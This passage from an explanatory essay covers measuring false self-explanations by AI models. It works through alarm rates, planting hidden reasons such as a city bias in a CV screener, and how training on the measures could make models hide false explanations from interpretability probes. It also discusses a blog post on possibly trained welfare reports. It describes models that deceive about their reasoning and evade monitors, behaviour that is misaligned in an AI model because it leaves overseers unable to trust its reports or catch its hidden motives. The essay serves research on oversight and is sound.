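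Most of the problem comes from the explanations the tool never read. Among the 212 it read and didn't flag, only 5 (about 2.4 percent) are false. The company should therefore report the unread explanations separately, as undetermined, rather than count them as passed.

The readable explanations probably won't be a random sample, because tracing tends to work better on short, simple prompts, where false explanations may be rarer. If only 10 of the 100 false explanations were readable, the tool would catch 8, and about 9.5 percent of the explanations without an alarm would be false.

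An alarm is also weaker evidence when false explanations are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 explanations were false, the tool would raise on average 2 correct alarms and about 20 false alarms.

### Measuring error rates with a planted reason

To test whether a tool catches 80 percent of false explanations, researchers need explanations they know are false. They can produce these by planting a reason, for instance by training a screening model to reject applicants from one city. They edit the city on CVs to confirm that it changes the model's decisions, then prompt the model to explain those decisions. An explanation is false if it rules out the city as a factor in a decision that the city changed.

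Measuring false alarms also requires true explanations, which could come from models trained to state the planted reason openly. The people running the tool shouldn't know which models were trained this way. With about 100 false explanations, the researchers could estimate an 80 percent detection rate to within 8 percentage points. Estimating an 8 percent false-alarm rate to within 2 points would take about 700 true explanations.

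Results from models with planted reasons may not carry over to ordinary models. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a planted hidden motive of exploiting reward-model biases. Its training included documents that explicitly described the biases, which may be why the researchers could find a feature for them. A reason that an ordinary model picks up gradually from varied text might be spread over many features, and so be harder to detect.

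Ordinary decisions can also have several causes at once, whereas a planted reason is usually chosen to be simple and strong. A tool tuned on planted reasons may learn features of the planting method that are absent elsewhere, much as CRV did poorly on GSM8K after training on arithmetic. Planting many kinds of reason by different methods would help, and so would testing the tool on kinds its developers had never seen. The measured rates would still be estimates for planted reasons only.

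### Training on the measures

Developers who can measure false explanations will want to train models to produce fewer of them. This training could improve the measurements without making the explanations any less false. Training on a model's reports can teach it which answers people approve of, and training on readings of its internal activity can lead it to represent the same thing in a form that the measuring tool misses.

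Suppose that after such training, the company's alarms fall from 38 to about 24. Either of two changes could explain the drop. Perhaps only 6 of the 250 readable explanations are now false, and the tool still catches 80 percent of them. Or perhaps 25 are still false, and the tool now catches only 20 percent of them.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger thezvi suspects something like this in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported that the model rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, up from 4 for Mythos Preview, while its internal emotion readings on such questions stayed at a similar level. The post compares the model to a pupil who learns to smile and give the expected answers once the school starts assessing mental health. It suggests that the pressure may have been indirect, and doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately training on these measures.

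Other explanations also fit. Anthropic attributes part of the increase to the model giving less weight to its own welfare, and says it can't tell whether this is healthy equanimity or a trained habit. The post acknowledges that the model may be reporting honestly on a state that differs during evaluations. The rating and the readings may also measure different things, since someone can judge their circumstances to be better without feeling happier. It is therefore unclear whether training made these reports less true.

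One of the post's arguments is weaker. The model's responses hardly changed when Anthropic phrased the questions more positively, and thezvi takes this as a sign that the model had recognised the evaluation. Anthropic treats the same result as evidence of robustness. If the responses had changed, a critic could have called the model suggestible, so the result is weak evidence unless someone predicted it beforehand.

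Developers can reduce the risk by using the measures only for diagnosis, as Anthropic did when it looked for badly designed training tasks. thezvi approves of this kind of use. But developers still select for good readings to some extent if they compare several versions of a model and release the one that scores best.

Developers can also set aside some tests that they never use to make training decisions. Prompt edits and interventions are better for this than another probe on the same activations, because they test whether the output depends on the stated cause. Training that makes one probe inaccurate may well make the other inaccurate too.

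A more ambitious response is to reward explanations for being true. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the explainer could improve only by getting better at predicting the results of experiments on an unchanged target model. A model trained to explain itself could also improve by changing its own computation until the results matched its explanations. This would be welcome if a screening model described in its explanations as ignoring names came to ignore them, but harmful if it did so only in the kinds of cases the experiments covered.

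Planted reasons can help distinguish a real improvement from a misleading one. Researchers could give a model with a planted reason the same training, then measure again what share of its false explanations the tool catches. If the rate is still near 80 percent, the fall in alarms in the ordinary model is more likely to reflect a real improvement. If it has dropped to 20 percent, the training has probably made false explanations harder to detect.
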